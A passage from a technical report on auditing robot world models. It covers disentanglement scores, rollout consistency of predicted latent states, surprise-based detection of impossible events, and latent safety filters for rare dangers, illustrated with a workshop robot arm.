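Correlated concepts can raise the mean correlation coefficient. If a model stores $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$ instead of the factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, the score is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the model mixes them in the same way. Distance and lighting could be correlated like this in the workshop.

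Extra latent variables can raise the disentanglement score. For one kind of linear mixture, the score was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many variables as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many. The workshop model has 512 variables and an auditor might label only a handful of concepts, so a high score would be weak evidence that the variables are disentangled.

A representation can score well even when it is missing concepts. The mean correlation coefficient stayed at 1 when a representation kept only one of several factors, because it was calculated only over the matched pairs. Averaging over all the concepts is safer but still hides failures. If a representation captures nine of ten concepts perfectly but doesn't capture the distance to a person at all, its average $R^2$ is still 0.9.

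Noise can also score well in small samples. In one test with half as many latent variables as samples, pure noise reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.83, while $R^2$ on held-out data stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues advise at least ten samples per latent variable, which means 5,120 for the workshop's 512 variables. The auditor has far more frames than that, but only 500 separate approaches. Joshi and colleagues approximate the score of noise as $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$ for $m$ variables and $n$ samples, which gives about 0.16 for the workshop if each approach counts as one sample. Noise therefore probably scores as high as 0.83 only in much smaller samples, but the auditor should still compute a baseline by scoring an equally large set of random numbers.

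### Usefulness and proposed replacements

A high score predicts usefulness only for some uses. Eastwood and colleagues compared 30 representations on 14 simple prediction tasks. With linear readouts, explicitness correlated with performance at 0.96, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. This suggests that explicitness is the most relevant of the three scores for a monitor, although the tasks were simple functions of the labelled factors, which favours explicitness.

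High standard scores may not mean that editing a latent variable will mainly change the intended concept. Mueller and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high. But when the team edited the unit that best matched each concept, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 across the settings they report, so the combined change to other concepts was typically larger than the intended change. Selectivity falls as the number of other concepts grows, which makes these values hard to compare with results from other experiments.

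Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a replacement for use when factors influence one another. Their T-MEX score starts from a table $V$ of which factors each latent variable should depend on. For every variable $u_j$ and factor $z_i$, a statistical test checks whether they are still related once all the other factors are known. The results form a second table $W$, and the score counts the disagreements:

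$$\text{T-MEX} = \sum_{i,j} \mathbf 1(V_{ij} \neq W_{ij}).$$

A score of 0 is best. In the rotated example, $V$ links each latent variable to one factor, but with enough data the tests would link both variables to both factors, so the score would be 2. The tests also work on blocks, because $u_j$ can be a group of latent variables.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues trained a model to isolate one of three related factors, then mixed the other two into its output. The $R^2$ for the intended factor fell only from 0.998 to 0.94. The $R^2$ for each of the other two factors also fell, so someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the output had become purer. T-MEX rose from 0.12 to 2. When the team used these outputs to estimate the effect of one variable on another, the error rose with T-MEX. They found a similar relationship in classifiers trained on videos of ants.

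T-MEX also has weaknesses. An auditor must label every factor that might be mixed in, and a powerful test gives the same result for a trace of lighting in the distance variable as for a complete mixture. Joshi and colleagues also found that T-MEX fails their tests for missing factors and for extra latent variables. It is still useful alongside $R^2$, which measures the size of the errors.

### Recommended scores

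No single score is reliable, so an auditor should choose a set of scores that fits the grade of match claimed. Every set needs separate results for each concept, measured on new approaches and compared with a noise baseline. The sets below are a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Grade of match | Main scores | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable function | $R^2$ and error in metres for a readout fixed in advance; for yes-or-no concepts, recall, false-alarm rate and calibration | Largest overestimates near the threshold; recall by approach |
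| A linear direction | The same scores with a linear readout | Explicitness, or the gap between linear and nonlinear readouts |
| A block | $R^2$ for the concept from the block alone; T-MEX with the block as one unit | $R^2$ for other concepts from the block, in scenes where they vary independently |
| One variable | $R^2$ from that variable alone; disentanglement and completeness with two types of readout; T-MEX | Rank-based mean correlation coefficient; selectivity of edits, measured on the model's predictions |

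## Checking that predicted latent states keep their meaning

A probe that is accurate on every camera image can still be wrong about the states a model predicts for the next two seconds. Auditors normally fit probes to encoded states, which the encoder computes from real observations. A planner or verifier uses predicted states instead, because an imagined future has no observations to encode, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes of a Dreamer-style model.

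The reading can be wrong for two reasons. The dynamics may lose information, so that a person disappears from the rollout, or the predicted state may still represent the person, but in a slightly different form from the one the readout learned.

A driving experiment comes close to the workshop case. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect obstacles from a world model's encoded states, then applied it unchanged to rollouts. The area under the ROC curve was 0.85 on encoded states, 0.79 after one predicted step, 0.74 after ten and 0.71 after 15. The obstacles stood still, so unpredictable movement cannot explain the decline. When the team removed the planner's obstacle coordinates and the mechanisms that relied on them, the car avoided none of nine obstacles. The planner's measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among five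 predictors, scored 0.52 as an obstacle detector, which is about chance.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the worsening readings mainly to the dynamics. They argue that a fixed mismatch between encoded and predicted states would degrade the readings equally at every step, whereas the readings kept getting worse. But the mismatch may also grow. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, found that predicted states drifted further from encoded ones as rollouts of a chaotic physical system went on. They trained the decoder, which turns latent states back into physical values, on predicted states as well as encoded ones. Forecasts stayed accurate for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87, with no extra parameters. Part of the gain came from better dynamics, since the new training term also affected the encoder and predictor. But the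 new decoder also made smaller errors on states that had drifted equally far, so better decoding accounted for some of the gain.

Control can be poor even when predicted states keep their meaning. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a decoder could still turn a model's predicted states into recognisable images, and the paper attributes most of the control failures to planning, timing or the choice of subgoals.

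### Faithful latent world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would take to rule out both problems. Let $z_t$ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the observations so far, $a_t$ the action and $\hat f$ the latent dynamics. The model is faithful if, once the encoder has seen enough frames, it meets two conditions:

1. Dynamics equivariance: predicting in latent space gives the same result as encoding after the real transition, so $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$.
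2. State sufficiency: two different true states never share a latent state, whether they occur in the same episode or in different ones.

Neither condition is enough alone. A collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same latent state, can satisfy the first condition perfectly. A latent state that copies the true state satisfies the second, no matter how bad the dynamics are.

If the model is faithful, applying the first condition repeatedly gives $\hat z_{t+k} = z_{t+k}$ for every $k$, so a readout that is correct on encoded states is also correct on predicted ones. However, the definition of faithfulness assumes that the current state and the action fully determine the next state. This assumption fails in a workshop, because the people in it choose where to walk.

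### Latent rollout consistency

To measure how far a model departs from the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose latent rollout consistency (LRC). It takes five steps:

1. Record many episodes of observations and actions.
2. Encode the start of each episode $e$.
3. Apply the dynamics $H$ times with the recorded actions and no new observations, which gives $\hat z_{e,H}$.
4. Encode the real observations up to step $H$, which gives $z_{e,H}$.
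5. Compare the two across episodes, where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded state:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}.$$

This is an $R^2$ for latent states, so a perfect score is 1. DreamerV3 samples its predictions, so its score uses the average of 500 rollouts from each starting point.

The procedure needs no labels, but a model can score highly even if its predictions lose a single concept. If a person's distance accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in the latent state, the dynamics could lose it completely and the model could still score 0.99. The auditor therefore also needs physical rollout consistency, which applies frozen probes to the predicted states and compares the readings with the true values. The two measures ranked models similarly in the study (rank correlation 0.81). The physical measure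 has the weakness already described: predicted states can drift away from the states the probes were trained on.

### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and learns from rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but does not reconstruct images. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is a JEPA that learns without rewards by predicting one step ahead. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright (Pendulum), to swing a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it (CartPole), and to move the tip of a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). One version of each model received the true physical state, including velocities, and another received only images.

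With images as input, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their predictions could be wrong within a few steps. To find out how, the researchers removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its frozen dynamics alone. The version that received true states still earned about 900 points out of 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole, as much as the original controller. The image version earned only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, so the removed networks had evidently been compensating for its poor predictions. Both versions did well on Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough.

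The same gap appeared in a larger test. A single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters learned 30 tasks, and its rewards showed no correlation with LRC at 30 steps ($\rho = -0.11$, $p = 0.56$). On most of the tasks with a walking robot, it earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero. This model received physical states rather than images, so images cannot be the only cause of poor rollouts. Good performance at the bench would therefore be weak evidence that the workshop model's rollouts are right.

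Images did make matters worse, partly because a single image does not show how fast things are moving. Probe errors for positions were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, while errors for velocities were between 3 and 22 per cent. To test how much velocity mattered, the researchers retrained the CartPole image models with true velocities as an extra input. The models had to predict velocity themselves during a rollout. The table gives LRC after ten steps, in per cent.

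| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Velocity helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not DreamerV3, possibly because it was present in DreamerV3's encoded states but not in its predicted ones. The improvement did not always last. A TD-MPC2 model with one image and the velocities fell from 79.5 per cent after ten steps to 5.0 per cent after 30. LeWM stayed accurate for 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that, so it still earned under 200 points, compared with 757 from true states.

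In a second intervention, the researchers replaced the images with CartPole's true state, passed through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible scrambling function. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. The scrambling preserves all the information, so these failures show that the form of the information also matters.

The results held up when the researchers tested each model on its own behaviour instead of random commands. They stress that they studied three model families in simple, deterministic environments, and offer the results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They do not claim that every latent world model fails this way, and they leave open what happens in environments that are random or partly hidden, such as a workshop, which is both.

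Longer training rollouts can fix much of the inconsistency. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, trained small models to predict 10 to 40 steps ahead and to model the change in the latent state. Their average LRC after one second was 96 to 98 per cent, compared with 37 to 51 per cent for one-step models. The new models could control Pendulum and Reacher from images, but CartPole remained unsolved.

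One CartPole configuration shows why the second condition matters. Its LRC was 88.9 per cent, but a nonlinear probe recovered the true state with an $R^2$ of only 0.39. Its predictions agreed well with encodings that had lost much of the information about the state. Schmidt and colleagues therefore add a retrieval test, which uses the predicted state to pick out the correct encoded future from among 512 wrong ones. This configuration succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

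### Surprise at impossible events

Another way to test predictions comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. A researcher shows a video model the first $C$ frames of a clip, has it predict the representation of the next $M$ frames, and measures the error once those frames are available:

$$S_t = \lVert P(E(V_{t:t+C})) - G(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1.$$

Here $V$ is the video, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $G$ the network that encodes the real future frames. The test assumes that a model will make larger errors on impossible events if it has learned how objects behave.

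Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Each pair of videos differed in one event, such as whether a ball reappeared from behind a screen. V-JEPA's error was larger on the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, against 50 per cent for guessing. Untrained networks scored near chance, so training mattered. Results were weaker on two other benchmarks, GRASP (66 per cent) and InfLevel-lab (62 per cent). They were also close to chance for solidity and collisions, the properties that matter most around a robot arm. For each physical property, the team also chose the number of context frames that gave the best result.

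A monitor in a workshop would have only one video, with no matched video for comparison. In the IntPhys test of whether objects persist, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016, so the two groups overlap heavily. Using each video's largest error separated them better, but Garrido and colleagues note that an object entering the scene also causes a spike because it is hard to predict. Someone walking into the workshop would also cause a spike, though nothing impossible had happened.

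In November 2026, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested directly whether such errors follow the laws of physics. They rendered a ball falling towards a platform that was either solid or had a gap in it:

| | Ball stops at the platform's height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Platform with a gap | Impossible | Possible |

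Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whichever platform was present. Its error depended on the ball's path, not on whether that path was physically possible. An experiment with only the gap would have made the model appear to detect impossible events. The team then chose an alarm threshold on separate scenes and kept it fixed. Balanced accuracy was 53.9 per cent, and the alarm went off for about 69 per cent of physically possible events, including every ball that came to rest on a solid platform.

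Other changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the error. For a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, repeating a single frame throughout a clip raised the average error relative to the original video, and changing the colours throughout lowered it. Maes and colleagues report that LeWM's surprise reliably detects implausible events, but Hristov and colleagues found that its error also rose when an object merely changed colour. Giving the model the wrong action raised the error too, so LeWM does use actions in its predictions.

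These experiments show that success on matched pairs does not establish what the error measures elsewhere. They do not overturn the 98 per cent result, which came from a different model and benchmark, and the platform test covers only one kind of rendered scene. Xu and Cai (2026) give another reason for caution in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. They tested a V-JEPA model early in its training on video from children's head-mounted cameras, comparing the error over the whole predicted clip with the error at the place and time of the violation. The two comparisons led to different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed the usual whole-clip test although its error at the violation was no larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

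Surprise is at best a sign that a prediction has failed. An auditor can measure it only after the real frames arrive, and it doesn't show which latent variables represent a person.

### Reading "person within reach" 1, 10 and 30 steps ahead

The workshop auditor can test the concept itself. In each of 200 test approaches, the auditor uses the depth scanners to find the first frame in which somebody is within 0.9 metres of the arm's base. The auditor starts rollouts 1, 10 and 30 steps (0.1, 1 and 3 seconds) before that frame and supplies the arm's recorded commands. The frozen readout gives a distance for each of 100 sampled rollouts.

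Under the workshop claim, the lowest of these readings may exceed the true distance by up to $0.10 + 0.01k$ metres at step $k$. The rollouts therefore count as detecting the person if the lowest reading is at most 1.01 metres at step 1 or 1.10 metres at step 10. Extending the formula beyond the claim's 20-step horizon gives 1.30 metres at step 30. Copying the current scene would not pass, because a person walking at 1.5 metres a second is about 1.05 metres away one step earlier and 2.4 metres away ten steps earlier.

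The auditor also needs two comparisons. One applies the readout to the encoded image from the moment itself. The other uses a readout refitted to predicted states from separate training approaches, with the scanners' later measurements as labels. Kwon and colleagues recommend a similar refit but lacked the labels for it. Suppose the numbers of people caught, out of 200, were as follows:

| Reading | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
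|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded image, original readout | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| Predicted states, original readout | 198 | 176 | 121 |
| Predicted states, refitted readout | 198 | 195 | 128 |

At ten steps, refitting recovers 19 of the 23 people lost between the first row and the second. The predicted states still contain most of the information, but the original readout no longer decodes it correctly. At 30 steps, refitting recovers only seven of 78. Either the dynamics have lost the information about these people, or no one could have predicted three seconds earlier where they would go. Another probe, trained to forecast the later distance directly from the encoded state at the start, can help distinguish these explanations. If it detects far more than 128 people without raising more false alarms, the information was available at the start and the dynamics failed to preserve it.

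The refitted readout is useful for diagnosis but isn't ready to replace the original. A person in a sampled rollout may turn left when the real person turned right, and fitting the readout to the real distance in such cases makes it return an average of the two. A replacement would have to pass the whole test again on new approaches.

The auditor must also run rollouts for cases where nobody comes near the arm, to check the claim's limit on false alarms. That limit restricts how many steps ahead the claim can cover. Someone just over 5 metres from the arm's base, moving at 1.6 metres a second, can cover 3.2 metres in 20 rollout steps, which leaves them about 1.8 metres away. In 30 steps they can cover 4.8 metres and be right beside it. Even a correct model would sometimes predict this approach when it doesn't happen, which could push false alarms over the limit.

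## Auditing rare and dangerous states

A world model may represent dangerous states worst of all, because training minimises the average error and such states are rare. Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows somebody in danger, and the model's error on that frame is 100 times the normal error. With a normal error of 1, the total over 100,000 frames is

$$99{,}999 \times 1 + 1 \times 100 = 100{,}099,$$

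and the dangerous frame contributes about 0.1 per cent of it. Reducing the error on ordinary frames by 0.1 per cent would lower the loss as much as bringing the dangerous frame up to the normal standard.

Developers can give dangerous frames more weight. In this example, each would have to count about 111 times for dangerous frames to make up a tenth of the loss. But 1,000 hours of footage at ten images a second would contain only 360 dangerous frames, and if each incident lasted two seconds, they would come from 18 incidents. The model could memorise those incidents and still fail on a new one.

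### Why a danger can be missing from the latent state

A readout for a rare danger can fail because the training data contained too few examples, because the sensors do not detect it, or because the training objective let the encoder discard the relevant information. Each cause needs a different remedy. The workshop entries are illustrative.

| Cause | In the workshop | How an auditor could recognise it | Possible remedy |
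|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Somebody lying on the floor beside the arm | Errors fall as developers add examples | Staged recordings |
| Sensors do not show it | A metal part hot enough to burn | A network trained directly on many labelled images also fails | Another sensor |
| Objective discards it | A hand at the edge of the image | A network trained directly on the images succeeds, but readouts of the latent state fail | A different objective or a separate encoder |

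*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides evidence for the first cause. Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of them. Its errors were concentrated in situations the data rarely covered. For example, given an unfamiliar maze, the model could reconstruct the moving object and its goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data, so its prediction started from the wrong maze. Likewise, a model whose training data rarely showed people lying down might reconstruct a person on the workshop floor as a more familiar object.

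Hansen and Wang reduced these errors by sampling tasks, rather than frames, equally often during training. They also used signs of likely error to choose what to record next, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 recordings. In the workshop, the recordings would need a mannequin, because the situations the model predicts worst may be ones that could hurt a person. More footage from the same camera cannot reveal a temperature, so Hansen and Wang's conclusion that such errors are inherently a problem of data coverage is too broad for a safety audit.

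### How a latent safety filter works

Much of the evidence about missing dangers comes from latent safety filters, which check each command before a robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes the standard design:

1. Developers label recorded observations as safe or failed. They train a classifier $\ell(z)$, called the margin function, to return a negative number for failure states and a positive number for safe ones.
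2. Reachability analysis finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It computes a safety value, $V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat f(z,a))\}$, where $\hat f$ is the latent dynamics. This is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it always takes the safest action.
3. An exact calculation is impractical for large latent states, so developers approximate $V$ through reinforcement learning on the model's rollouts. This also produces a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.
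4. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed command. If its safety value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls the states with a negative value the backward reachable set. In the workshop, failure could mean that a person is within 0.9 metres while the arm is still moving fast. Suppose the arm takes 0.4 seconds to slow down and a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, covering 0.6 metres in that time. A person 1.4 metres away is still outside the arm's reach, but even if the arm brakes immediately, they will get within 0.8 metres before it has slowed, so the safety value is −0.1 metres. At 1.6 metres the value is +0.1, but another tenth of a second at full speed would lower it to −0.05, so the filter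 has to brake at once.

Every step depends on the latent state. If that state doesn't encode the person, the classifier cannot flag the failure and reachability analysis cannot predict it.

### When the sensors do not show the danger

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested latent world models on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. One world model received only colour images, and another also received infrared images. The filter using the infrared model lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the filter using the colour-only model failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

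Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the observations do not show whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. Their diagnostic estimates the mutual information between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, as a share of the uncertainty $H(Y)$ about the label:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ge \frac{H(Y) - H(\hat P, Q)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(\hat P, Q)$ is the error of a linear probe's predicted probabilities. A score of 1 means that the observation settles the question. Colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Plain accuracy made the colour images look much better, at 87 per cent against 97 per cent.

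A low score can mean either that the image lacks the information or that the encoder failed to store it in a linear form, so an auditor should also train a network directly on the images.

A second diagnostic tests for prediction gaps, where the observations show a failure once it happens but are not enough to forecast it reliably. The auditor runs the model for 16 steps without new observations and compares the predicted safety labels with the true ones. Kim and colleagues used this diagnostic on a task in which the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill clearly (a score of 0.962 on the first diagnostic), but they do not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model with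 a touch sensor did so only once.

The overall rollout scores barely showed this problem. The colour-only model got an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch got 0.991, where 1 means every prediction is right. In the cases where the two models disagreed, they scored 0 and 0.738 respectively. An auditor who has a second model with better sensors should look at these cases separately.

Training can partly make up for a missing sensor. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information score stayed low, at 0.15, and the filter acted earlier and at more varied temperatures than the one with an infrared camera. Apparently, the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk but could not estimate how hot the wax was.

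For the rice task, conformal calibration lowered the failure probability at which the filter steps in. This method uses known failures to set a threshold that should let through only a chosen share of similar failures, here 12 per cent. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Both filters then allowed 14 per cent of the pours from a full bottle, but the colour-only filter stopped 82 per cent of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 40 per cent for the filter with touch. Calibration limited the missed spills but could not supply the information the colour-only model lacked, so its filter stopped many safe pours.

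### When the encoder discards what the camera shows

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a clear example of an encoder losing information about a visible danger. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that showed the block. The team created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other.

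One study compared three ways of giving a filter a latent state. In each case, the filter was conformally calibrated with a target of letting through at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
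| World model trained with safety labels added | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no trace of the block. Its filter still met the overall target, because the target averages over all hazards and the filter could detect most collisions with walls. An auditor who saw only the 1.8 per cent would not know that the filter missed nearly one in six of the collisions caused by the block.

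The training objective is the likely explanation. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) adds an objective to discourage encoders from discarding information needed for control, in which a network must reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states. Mootz and colleagues used this objective, and the encoder still dropped information about the block, perhaps because the training actions were random and the block's position revealed little about them.

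They also propose a measure, called the overlap, that an auditor can compute from labelled recordings. The auditor groups similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculates the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. Any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to accept no recorded hazard. The overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate encoder. The values depend on how fine the cells are, so they are useful mainly for comparing latent states under the same division.

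A separate encoder is a practical fix for a filter, although the evidence comes from one simulated maze. It helps less with auditing the world model, because it evaluates an action from the current images and the world model's own predictions still omit the block. A verifier that used those predictions would treat the corridor as empty.

### When the model is in unfamiliar territory

Even if the encoder preserves the right information, the dynamics can fail in situations unlike the training data. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*, a simulated car drives into a failure region that the training data never covered. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe position. A filter that relied on this prediction would approve the action.

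The paper's own filter, UNISafe, uses several networks that each predict the next latent state. If their disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the situation as a failure. The margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. Reachability analysis then steers the robot away from known failures and from situations in which the networks disagree. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41 per cent of the time without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more, replacing about 38 per cent of actions compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter.

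UNISafe calibrates its threshold on familiar recordings, which limits how often the filter mistakenly flags them as unfamiliar. The calibration doesn't guarantee that the filter will flag every unfamiliar situation, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-type world models on four simulated control tasks. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The networks' disagreement then fell, even though the predictions remained far from what would have happened. In the workshop, a rollout that started with somebody in an unusual position could turn into an ordinary scene on which the networks agreed.

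In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found this kind of false confidence in a simulated car. They added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, that raised the car's speed by half. Disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone, and UNISafe failed to prevent a collision. Another filter, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts its threshold when its safety values are inconsistent with one another. It also failed, because values learned from a wrong model can still be consistent.

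Cao and Bansal instead measured the model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$. It uses recent errors to set a radius $r$ around the next prediction, and then acts on the lowest safety value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le r} V(z).$$

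If predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter interferes little. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

The team replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the three earlier filters. Each filter faced only 20 failing throws per condition, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. UNISafe did better in some tests. It had the fewest failures in a simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, though it often stalled the robot.

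The new filter can respond only after an error appears, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their guarantee about the radius also assumes that new recordings resemble those used for calibration, which may stop being true once the filter changes the robot's behavior. Comparing two latent states doesn't help if the encoder has left the danger out of both. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system in which the latent predictions are exact and every latent signal indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe, so a monitor that reads only the latent state cannot detect the failure.

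### Crashes and generated scenarios

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that standard driving data sets contain almost no collisions, partly because drivers usually act in time to prevent them. A model trained on these recordings can therefore learn that dangerous situations end safely.

The paper used 100 dashcam videos that all ended in a crash. Each model was given an image from about half a second before impact and the path of the car carrying the camera. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9 and 12 per cent of the scenes. In nearly two-thirds of scenes, these models either changed the car's given path or kept the gap to the other vehicle from closing. In some others, the other vehicle vanished. A workshop model could have the same bias, because its footage would show people stepping back from the arm and never being struck.

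The team's own model, trained on 6,194 crash clips as well as routine driving, predicted the collision in 86 per cent of scenes. The team also changed the loss to give extra weight to the areas occupied by other road users, because the ordinary loss counts every part of the image equally and is therefore dominated by the background. Their comparison with and without this weighting measured how well generated road users followed prescribed paths, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed to the 86 per cent. The test videos came from the same collection as the training crashes, which probably gave the team's model an advantage.

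Training on crashes made false alarms somewhat more common. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model predicted a collision in 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other two. In a test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the team used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista chose it at nine. Before the crossing, the new model braked unnecessarily three times, always at the last decision point.

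Real accident footage is scarce, and a workshop may have none. Developers can generate dangerous scenarios instead, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) warns that a generator may optimise a crude measure of danger and produce scenarios that are physically implausible or cover only a narrow set of cases. The paper also finds no standard way to measure how well generated scenarios cover rare events, how realistic they are, or whether they make driving safer. Many generators produce only vehicle paths, so a video model cannot learn from them what an accident looks like.

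Simulated failures are still promising as training data. *SAFER* (2026) trains a driving model on simulations of partly trained drivers' mistakes and their consequences, with an expert rating every state. It reports that the model's collision-risk output predicts collisions in recorded driving without false alarms. But generated scenarios are weaker evidence in a final test, because if the generator never produces a person lying on the floor, a model can pass every test and still miss that person. The workshop auditor should test on staged scenes with real sensors and mannequins.

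### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Suppose a readout misses a fraction $p$ of dangerous cases. The chance that it misses none of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. A test without misses rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every miss rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even a single miss makes the required test considerably larger:

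| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Small tests therefore prove little about rare failures. The wax filters that lifted the pan in all 20 trials could still fail about 14 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 100 per cent for their success rate.

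Waiting for 30,000 dangerous cases to occur naturally is impractical. If people approached the arm ten times an hour and one approach in 100 was dangerous, collecting them would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation. Staging them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

These numbers assume that each case is a fresh, independent draw from the conditions the claim covers. Frames from one approach are not independent, since errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

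$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

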